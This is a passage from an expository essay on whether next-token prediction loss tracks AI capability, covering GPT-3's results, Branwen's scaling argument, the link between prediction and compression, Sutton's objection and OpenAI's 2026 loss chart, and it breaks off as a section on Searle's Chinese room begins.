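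In one task, GPT-3 had to remove stray punctuation from inside a word. It got 8% of the words right when the prompt contained only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. In another, Brown and colleagues defined invented words and asked for sentences that used them. They defined to "screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went outside for ice cream. GPT-3 also scored 65% on analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant.

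GPT-3 also failed at some easy tasks. It almost never recovered a word spelled backwards, it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

The scaling laws had predicted only a lower loss. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, but the model also had broad abilities that nobody had trained for directly. Larger models also gained more from the examples in the prompt than smaller ones did. If a better predictor was also a better learner, then a lower loss might reflect something like greater intelligence, and anyone with enough money could buy the compute to lower it further.

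Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had already met in training. They thought it varied by task: translation must have been learned in training, while unscrambling words and using invented words looked more like new learning. This matters for the assumption of generality, because a model that only recognises tasks can handle everything found on the internet and still fail at tasks that are new.

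### Branwen's argument

Branwen's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* begins with the order in which a network learns. People write about a world of causes, objects and other people, so their text carries traces of all of these, but the network learns the easiest regularities first. It learns how common each letter is, then which words exist, then which words tend to appear together, then grammar. Its sentences begin to make sense at a loss of about 2 bits per character, a figure Branwen offers as an illustration. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for the first stage when they split the loss by the amount of context a model uses. The part that depends only on token frequency quickly falls to its minimum.

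Once a network has learned the easy regularities, its remaining errors concern harder things. It treats a dead character as alive, predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or mixes up who is deceiving whom at a dinner party. It has to correct these errors to reduce the loss further, and Branwen thinks it can do so only by modelling causes, reasoning and people's minds.

Branwen grants that a network can at first predict sums by memorising the answers, since a table of tens of thousands of sums may take no more room in the network than a general method of adding. But the table has to grow with every new sum, while the method stays the same size. With enough text, the method takes less room than the table, and training moves the network towards it. The simplest accurate predictor of arithmetic then "just is arithmetic", and Branwen expects the same of reasoning in general.

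GPT-3's addition scores are a fair test of this, because the number of possible sums grows a hundredfold with each extra digit. The last column below shows what GPT-3 would have scored with a constant error rate per digit, set to match its three-digit result.

| Digits in each number | Possible sums | GPT-3's score | Score at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 1 million | 80% | 80% |
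| 4 | 100 million | about 25% | 74% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 9–10% | 69% |

GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit sums shows little, because a network could have memorised them all. The three-digit result is better evidence. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall. But its accuracy collapsed at four and five digits, which would not have happened if it had learned the general method. Part of the cause was that GPT-3's tokens split numbers into pieces, and Branwen notes that writing the numbers with commas markedly improved its five-digit addition. GPT-3 had learned more than a table of answers but had not fully learned arithmetic. Scale did help, since the next largest model, with 13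 billion parameters, got only half the two-digit sums right.

### How little reasoning adds to the loss

Branwen illustrates the harder errors with a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she", or "he", likes sweet things. A model that has not learned how names relate to gender gives each pronoun a probability of one half, which adds 1 bit to its loss, while a model that gives "she" a probability of 1 adds none. The sentence is 73 characters long, so the second model's advantage is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. If a choice like this comes up once in a hundred characters, complete mastery of pronouns lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits per character.

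Rarer problems affect the loss even less. Suppose that once in 10,000 characters a story depends on whether somebody is still alive. Knowing the answer instead of guessing lowers the loss by 0.0001 bits per character. A confident mistake has a larger effect, but even if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in a thousand, that adds about 10 bits, or 0.001 bits per character. The uncertainty about the floor in the Chinchilla formula is much larger, at a tenth of a nat per token, or roughly 0.03 bits per character, so nobody can tell from a loss curve whether a model has learned to track who is alive.

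Branwen takes this as a reason to value the last small reductions in loss most, since they require the most thought. This is only partly right, because some of the remaining loss comes from randomness in the text itself. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a word doesn't show how much of it comes from this randomness and how much from the model's errors. Human judges are needed to estimate how open the choice of word was.

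GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's, though Branwen's essay concludes that it was half. The essay compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 with about 1.73 for GPT-3, but the first figure is in bits per token and the second is in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues used for the scaling laws. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as unsure, did nearly halve, from 10 to 5.6.

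The correction makes GPT-3 more impressive in one way, because it gained its new abilities from a smaller improvement in loss than Branwen thought. It also weakens Branwen's forecast that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24 nats. That forecast extended the curve using a formula with no lower limit on loss. In the Chinchilla fits, the limit is 1.7 to 1.8 nats, though for a different collection of text, so a loss of 1.24 may be impossible for any predictor.

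### Sutskever's version: prediction as compression

Sutskever put the argument more directly in a 2023 interview, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He accepted that prediction is statistics, but said that to compress the statistics, a predictor has to understand what in the world creates them. For example, a century of tide tables fills many volumes, but a short program that calculates the pull of the moon and sun can reproduce most of their contents, and whoever finds that program has learned why the tides rise. In a lecture the same year, Sutskever linked this idea to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Jakub Pachocki, his successor at OpenAI, restated the argument about compression in 2026.

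The link between prediction and compression is exact. Take the line from 0 to 1 and give every possible text its own stretch of it, in dictionary order, as wide as the probability that the model assigns to the text. To compress a text, write down a binary fraction that falls within its stretch. A stretch of width p needs at most −log₂ p + 2 binary digits. Since p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the text, its logarithm is a sum:

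compressed length ≤ Σ −log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens) + 2

The sum on the right is the model's total loss in bits. This method, called arithmetic coding, therefore turns any predictor into a compressor whose file length is within 2 bits of the predictor's total loss. At GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats, or 2.5 bits, per token, a thousand tokens of English shrink to about a thirteenth of their size. The file must also include the model's parameters, because nobody can unpack it without the model, but their share of the total size becomes negligible if the model compresses enough text.

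Researchers often state the converse, that a good compressor is a good predictor. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved this for monotone compressors, which preserve the dictionary order of texts when encoding them. To turn such a compressor into a predictor, they feed random bits into its decompressor. A text with an n-bit code comes out with a probability of at least 2^(−n), so the predictor's loss is no higher than the compressor's average code length. Because the codes are in order, all texts that share a beginning come from one unbroken range of random inputs. A quick search finds the ends of each range, and comparing the sizes of the ranges gives the probability of each next token.

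Without the ordering, the converse fails if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist because much of their field depends on them. Suppose that every text consists of a long scrambled passage followed by the short key from which a cipher program generated it. A compressor can store only the key and rerun the cipher to recover the passage. A predictor reads from left to right, so it reaches the passage before the key. Unless it can break the cipher, it can only guess each digit, so its excess loss grows with the length of the passage.

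This counts against the strongest reading of Sutskever's claim. The underlying reality in the cipher example is very simple, yet a predictor that had learned exactly how the cipher works would have no lower loss than one that treated the passage as noise. People rarely write texts like this, so the practical consequences for language models are small. But Mazor and colleagues think their result explains why text predictors built from ordinary compression programs perform poorly.

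Rushing and Gomez-Lavin question a different step, the inference from a compact summary of text to a simulation of the world. That inference relies on statistical guarantees about simple models, and critics dispute whether the technical notions of simplicity involved support those guarantees. Also, no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and nothing ensures that training finds the shortest program or one close to it.

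A program that makes zip files is also an everyday counterexample, since it compresses text and plainly doesn't understand it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies that all compression picks up some structure but that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". A stenographer and the astronomer Tycho Brahe both compress, but only Brahe's compression makes the heavens easier to understand. For language models, the question is then whether they have picked up the structure of the world or that of people's sentences about it.

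### Does better compression go with more ability?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well language models compress text with how well they do on tests. The study covered 31 public models from many organisations and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The models compressed recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, which they were unlikely to have seen in training. Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher on the benchmarks. The relationship was almost a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.93, and on average a model's score was within about 3 percentage points of that line.

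The relationship was stronger when the text matched the test. Mathematics scores had a correlation of −0.95 with compression of mathematics papers, but only −0.62 with compression of general web pages. So different samples of text don't all measure one general quality. A model seems to get better at mathematics as it gets better at predicting mathematical writing, which fits Branwen's view that hard abilities improve the prediction of only a few relevant texts.

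The study covers only pretrained models with no further training and uses passages of up to 1,900 tokens. Huang and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to weak models. The correlation also can't show that compression causes the ability, since more compute and better data could improve both. The study is strong evidence that compression tracks useful performance, which is what the benchmarks measure, but they don't show how the models achieve it.

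### People as a benchmark

Branwen used human performance as the benchmark for a low enough loss. Drawing on experiments in which people guess the next letter of a text, Branwen put the human loss at about 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted as well as that. By a rough conversion, GPT-3 already had. Its loss was 2.5 bits per token, and the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 4.2 characters per token, which gives 0.6 bits per character. The models that Huang and colleagues tested on web pages in 2024 scored between roughly 0.52 and 0.66 bits per character.

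*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did much worse than language models at predicting the same web text. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses, one token at a time, and saw the right answer after each. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, participants estimated the odds between two candidate tokens so that the researchers could compare perplexity, and people again did worse than fairly small models.

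The comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't think in tokens, and the gap narrowed a lot when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. But the comparison still removes the human benchmark from the argument and undermines Branwen's estimate that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a person and would need roughly two million times as much compute to catch up. One of the few figures behind that estimate was a human perplexity of 12, which Shlegeris and colleagues traced to a study that asked people how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models, and extended the curve far beyond them.

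A model can match people's average loss without matching their understanding, because better predictions on some text can offset worse predictions elsewhere. Language models capture the frequencies of thousands of rare names and the conventions of many kinds of web page, which can easily outweigh some foolish errors about everyday things such as cheese. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that models' wider general knowledge may distort the comparison with people, and adds that an excellent next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Branwen set a stricter condition, imagining a model that does as well as a person on "every string". Such a model would answer any question a person could, but a human-level average loss doesn't imply that a model meets this condition.

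### Shortcuts between memory and understanding

The argument is persuasive for ideal prediction. Branwen writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice" for it, which almost understates the performance required. If a web page gives a very large number and then its prime factors, an ideal predictor has to factor the number to predict the text. No person could match such a predictor. The only other explanation for its success would be an impossibly large table of answers, which philosophers have discussed as a thought experiment. But real models fall well short of the ideal, and the argument doesn't establish which abilities appear as models approach it.

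There are also other possibilities besides memorising and understanding. To add 36 and 59, a network could estimate that the total is between 91 and 99, look up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and answer 95. This works perfectly as long as the estimate is close enough. Longer numbers require a far more precise estimate, and without one the score collapses. GPT-3's scores don't rule out a mixture of methods like this. A network might handle causes and motives in the same way, with thousands of rules of thumb that each work over a limited range.

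The general method beats the shortcuts only if the training text contains enough cases in which the shortcuts fail, and if predicting those cases correctly lowers the average loss by more than anything else the network could have learned with the same parameters. In a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen says that a language model memorises an enormous number of facts before it becomes worthwhile to learn to reason, because facts lower the loss a great deal while reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token. Brown and colleagues listed the equal weighting of all tokens among the limitations of their method.

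Branwen had already raised most of these doubts in the original 2020 essay, calling the argument "logically impeccable" but adding that it never seemed convincing and felt too much like a magic trick. Theorists know several algorithms that would solve every problem in principle but would need a computer larger than the universe. Text prediction might have been another of these. It might have needed more text than exists, far larger networks, or a different design, or the networks might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

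GPT-3's success changed Branwen's mind. The information theory shows only that a good enough predictor would have to be very capable. The evidence that training can produce one comes from observing trained models, so the argument is empirical. Later models have greatly strengthened the case that learning to predict produces ability. The case that it produces understanding remains weaker, because good enough shortcuts would lead to the same behaviour. Researchers can sometimes settle the question by looking inside a network, as they did with one that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

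### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* many supporters of scaling cite, rejected the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton said that language models imitate people, and that imitating someone who has a model of the world is not the same as having one. He thinks intelligence requires predicting what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say.

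Sutton also objected that text prediction has no goal. In learning from rewards, the reward indicates whether an action was good, whereas in text prediction the next token counts as right simply because somebody wrote it. Nor does a model learn from surprise once it is in use, since its parameters stay the same when a user gives an unexpected answer. He believes that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually overtake language models, as general methods overtook those built on human knowledge.

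The usual reply to the first objection is that people write about what happened. A laboratory report describes a procedure and then gives a measurement, and a newspaper describes a match and then gives the score. When the earlier text determines the outcome, a model that can work it out will predict the words better. This is also Sutskever's point, since the reality behind a sentence includes both the writer and what the writer saw. The reply is sound but limited, because the model gets only the outcomes that people chose to record, and pretraining gives it no way to rerun an experiment with one thing changed.

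Human error complicates this argument, because a model that predicts a web forum well must predict its myths as well as its facts. Branwen answers that "truth is one and error many", meaning that a single accurate picture of the world helps to predict a vast range of texts, while each mistake helps with only a few. This is plausible for random mistakes but less so for popular ones, which are as regular as facts. The loss therefore rewards a model for representing both what is true and what people believe, and for telling from the context which is about to appear. A model that does this well has arguably learned more than one that has learned only the truth, but nothing in pretraining pushes it to prefer the truth in its own answers.

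Sutton's complaint about goals has had the most practical effect. In the later stages of training, a model now earns a reward if its code runs or its proof checks, so it learns from the results of its actions as well as from text. Defenders of language models can fairly say that this works so well because pretraining already supplied the knowledge. Even so, training with rewards departs from the claim that prediction is enough, which Brown and colleagues never fully endorsed. In the paper that introduced GPT-3, they wrote that scaling up pure prediction would probably "hit limits", and they suggested adding rewards, human feedback and images.

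## OpenAI's record of prediction loss and ability, 2022 to 2026

If learning to predict text forces a network to learn about the world, models should become more capable as their prediction loss falls. Huang and colleagues checked this on public models in 2024, but the companies with the strongest models rarely published those models' losses. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for thirteen of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The figures are relevant to a dispute that began in 2022 over whether models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow.

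### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Their examples included following logical arguments, understanding sports and recognising figures of speech. Scores on tests of these abilities stay low over a long range of model sizes and then rise sharply. If abilities arrive like this, nobody can predict from today's models what the next one will be able to do.

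Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this definition too broad, since it would make almost every human ability emergent, including speech, which children lack at first. They prefer a stricter definition that Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed in 2023, under which an ability is emergent only if it appears both sharply and unpredictably. Schaeffer and his co-authors then argued that much of the sharpness comes from how researchers score the tests.

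Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and scores a point only if all ten digits are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of scoring the point is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 95%, the score rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly learned to do arithmetic. Schaeffer and his colleagues found this pattern when they tested real GPT models on arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, instead of marking it right or wrong. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

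The jumps still matter, because a computer program with one wrong line often fails to run, so all-or-nothing marking can be closer to what a user cares about than the smooth measure is. The argument is stronger against the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, since anyone who had tracked the accuracy per digit could have calculated when the score would rise sharply. But they would have had to choose the right ability to track beforehand. The choice of metric also doesn't explain every failure. GPT-3's accuracy fell too steeply on longer sums to fit a constant error rate per digit.

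### Thirteen base models and one body of code

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, although modern AI looks like a collection of techniques for different purposes. Models reach nearly full marks on tests of ability within a few years, so he recommends the loss as a longer-lasting measure of progress. He also wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they are better at monitoring their models.

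Each figure is the loss of a base model, which is the network at the end of pretraining. OpenAI measured each one on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The values below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report on the chart.

| Date | Model | Loss | Ability marked on OpenAI's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | fluent conversation |
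| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | better answers when it thinks first |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
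| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | unreleased internal model | 0.732 | |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to a choice among 2.1. The losses are much lower than GPT-3's 1.73 because code is more repetitive than prose, which also means they can't be compared with the floor in the Chinchilla formula.

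These small differences in loss multiply over a long passage, as errors do over the ten digits. If a model's average loss over n tokens is L nats, it gives the whole passage a probability of e^(−nL). The loss fell by 0.127 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the probability of the exact text the programmer wrote rose by a factor of e^12.7, or about 330,000. A user rarely needs that exact text, since many different programs do the same job, so this factor greatly overstates the practical gain, but it does show why a change in the second decimal place of the loss might matter.

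Pachocki reports that in OpenAI's internal tests on unsolved mathematical problems, major results began to arrive one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This resembles emergence in Wei's sense, but a proof is an extreme case of the ten-digit number, because many more steps must all be right. If a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it succeeds about once in 440 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about once in seven. Real models improve these odds by checking their work and backtracking, but steady improvement in single steps could still look like a sudden gain in mathematical ability. OpenAI's systems also worked on these problems in large teams and used a lot of computation, so the base model's loss can't fully explain these results.

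The same problem affects the whole right-hand column of the table. The table pairs the losses of base models with the abilities of finished products that had been trained further.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The loss fell by only 0.025 in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by five times as much in the next eleven months. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times because the result depends on how one fits the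 trend, which is unsurprising with so few points. About three quarters of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so starting the first line at GPT-4 gives a flatter slope and a larger break.

The break could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Pachocki thinks this effect explains only a small part of the break and mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's pretraining staff said that people came up with all the important ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the staff developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's programming assistant.

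The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. This commenter thinks OpenAI failed to train larger base models for about two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Figures from Anthropic, a rival company, fit this account fairly well. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that it also steepened in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI were already doing most of the work at both companies, one might expect a similar break in both curves.

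The scaling laws relate loss to compute, but the chart relates it to dates. This matters for the assumption of regularity, because a sceptic in 2025 could have concluded from OpenAI's nearly flat losses, had they been public, that scaling had stopped working. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining is still worthwhile, and would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of scale. It was larger than OpenAI's other models of the time and had a clearly lower loss, in the middle of the flat stretch. The models after it had higher losses again, which suggests that OpenAI had stopped using the extra scale even though it still worked.

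Compute also explains less of the improvement than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3 took.

### Better text and better designs

If compute accounts for only part of the progress, the rest must come from using it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better training text from that of better recipes for designing and training a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Better text had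 the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The gains were largely independent, so combining them was equivalent to using about 44 times the compute.

The 2019 training text held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 engineers were filtering scrapes of the whole internet, in some cases with a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

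The scaling laws don't cover the effect of better text, because they describe what happens when the amount of text grows and its quality stays the same. The finding makes "just add more" a poor description of what the laboratories did. It doesn't refute Sutton's case for general methods, since a trained filter is also a product of learning and computation.

Patel and Han's largest models were trained with 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and they warn that the result may not carry over to larger models. Bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may be able to absorb everything. They also think that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training from breaking down as networks grow. A test on small models can't detect that benefit.

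They chose benchmarks over loss because, when models have trained on different text, a fixed test text favours whichever model trained on more material like it. The same problem applies to OpenAI's chart.

### What could distort the chart

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried after OpenAI published its figures that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. He pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has become no more intelligent in any other way.

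Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 public reasoning models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models. The losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and his results were much the same whichever he used. This suggests that code is generally a reasonable text to measure loss on, but it can't show how OpenAI changed its own mixture of training text. Losses on his nine separate datasets also agreed less closely than losses on the three groups he combined them into, and OpenAI used only one source.

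The sample was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the figures, takes this seriously but doubts that the curve is an artefact. This doubt seems right because every model had to predict the same sample. An unusually hard or easy sample would raise or lower all the losses together, but would not by itself produce a break in February 2026.

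The commentary also mentions a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, while GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo would have had a loss of 0.957 instead of 0.909, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would represent a real improvement of more than 5%. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its progress up to 2024 was better than it looks. The tokenizer change would not explain the 2026 break.

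Nobody knows the floor for this sample either. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. If the floor is 0.30, OpenAI removed a third of the avoidable loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and reaching 0.70 would remove 13% of what remains. If the floor is 0.65, OpenAI removed two thirds, and reaching 0.70 would remove more than half of the rest. Forecasters who extend the straight line are in effect assuming that the floor is still far away.

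### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss a large part of what happened after 2023, as Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next.

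Kaplan compared the losses with an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these pairs for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. It also beats GPT-4.5, which predicts much better than either. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

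In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that worked. Models such as o1 and o3 learned this way to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Writing out the reasoning matters because a Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that writes a thousand tokens does about a thousand times as much calculation as one that answers in a single token.

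Laboratories can therefore scale up two more things, the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning during use. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. As with the scaling laws, progress is steady, but each equal gain takes more training than the last. This pattern is newer and less tested than the scaling laws, and it concerns scores on chosen tasks, which again depend on the choice of metric.

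*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a research note by the group Epoch AI, finds that progress on Epoch AI's capability index accelerated at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. A second Epoch AI note, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, adds that laboratories increased reinforcement learning, reasoning and computation during use within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the second note's four measures didn't accelerate. It comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the new ability is narrower than the index implies, which counts against the assumption of generality.

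OpenAI's chart shows the opposite mismatch in 2026, when the loss began to fall several times faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching acceleration. In a preliminary note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers proposed that models differ in how well they predict and in how well they use extra tokens of output, and that a benchmark score depends on both. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens from 2024 and mainly in prediction in 2026, so that ability kept rising at a similar rate. This is plausible but hard to check without an independent measure of how well a model uses its tokens.

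Ivanov estimated how much of the progress comes from something other than lower prediction loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a public model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models as a whole. This suggests that about 52% of the pace would remain if losses stopped falling, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The sample was small, at nineteen models, and he doubts whether the figure applies to the leading companies. Loss still matters considerably, since his formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

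Pachocki can accept nearly all of this, because he thinks reinforcement learning draws out abilities that prediction has already put into the network. Raschka agrees that pretraining supplies the knowledge and that later training gives the model access to it. Kaplan writes instead that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The table of index scores fits either description. Letting a base model attempt a hard problem many thousands of times could help distinguish them. If it sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning may only make a rare success common. If it never does, the later training has probably added a new ability.

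### Could these figures have refuted the strong hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong scaling hypothesis impossible to refute as it stands. They contrast it with work in cognitive science, where some researchers also call human abilities emergent. Those researchers start from abilities people are known to have, such as using grammatical rules, and try to explain how simple units could produce them. Their explanations can fail, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask scaling researchers to take a similar risk by naming the abilities before training the model and choosing several different measures in advance.

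OpenAI's chart mostly supports their complaint. The company added the labels after it knew what the models could do, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If GPT-5.6 Sol had turned out to be very good at chemistry and bad at hacking, OpenAI would have labeled the chart differently, and it would have looked just as convincing.

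Pachocki's one forecast is that still more transformative abilities will appear once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and thinks researchers may not be testing for them yet. This improves on the 2020 hypothesis by giving a number. At the rate METR measured, OpenAI would get from its internal model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about ten weeks. But the forecast is still hard to prove wrong, because a believer can find some impressive new ability in almost any new model and call it transformative. Pachocki's admission also fits another of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's worries, that we lack a theory of what abilities an artificial system is likely to have and so don't know what to test for.

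Other readings of the strong hypothesis can be tested against the figures. The reading that ability depends on loss alone is false, because it can't explain why o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every text that contains one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still have any level of ability.

A more moderate version holds that lower loss brings more ability, other things being equal. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 allow a rough test, since neither is one of the reasoning models that began with o1. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored ten points higher, which fits the moderate version. The results for Ivanov's 19 models and the 31 that Huang and colleagues studied are also consistent with it.

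That version concerns average ability, which is much easier to forecast than any particular skill. Once a company knows the loss of its next base model, it could use a formula like Ivanov's to publish an expected index score before any reinforcement learning, then test the prediction. Someone who did this for OpenAI's models at the start of 2026, assuming that the index would keep pace with the loss, would probably have predicted scores that were too high.

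## The Chinese room

OpenAI's figures measure what its models can do. Someone could accept all of them, expect the next models to do better, and still deny that any of these models understands language. Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument for this position in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He assumed that a program could one day converse as well as a person, and argued that it still would not understand the conversation.

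### The man who follows the rules

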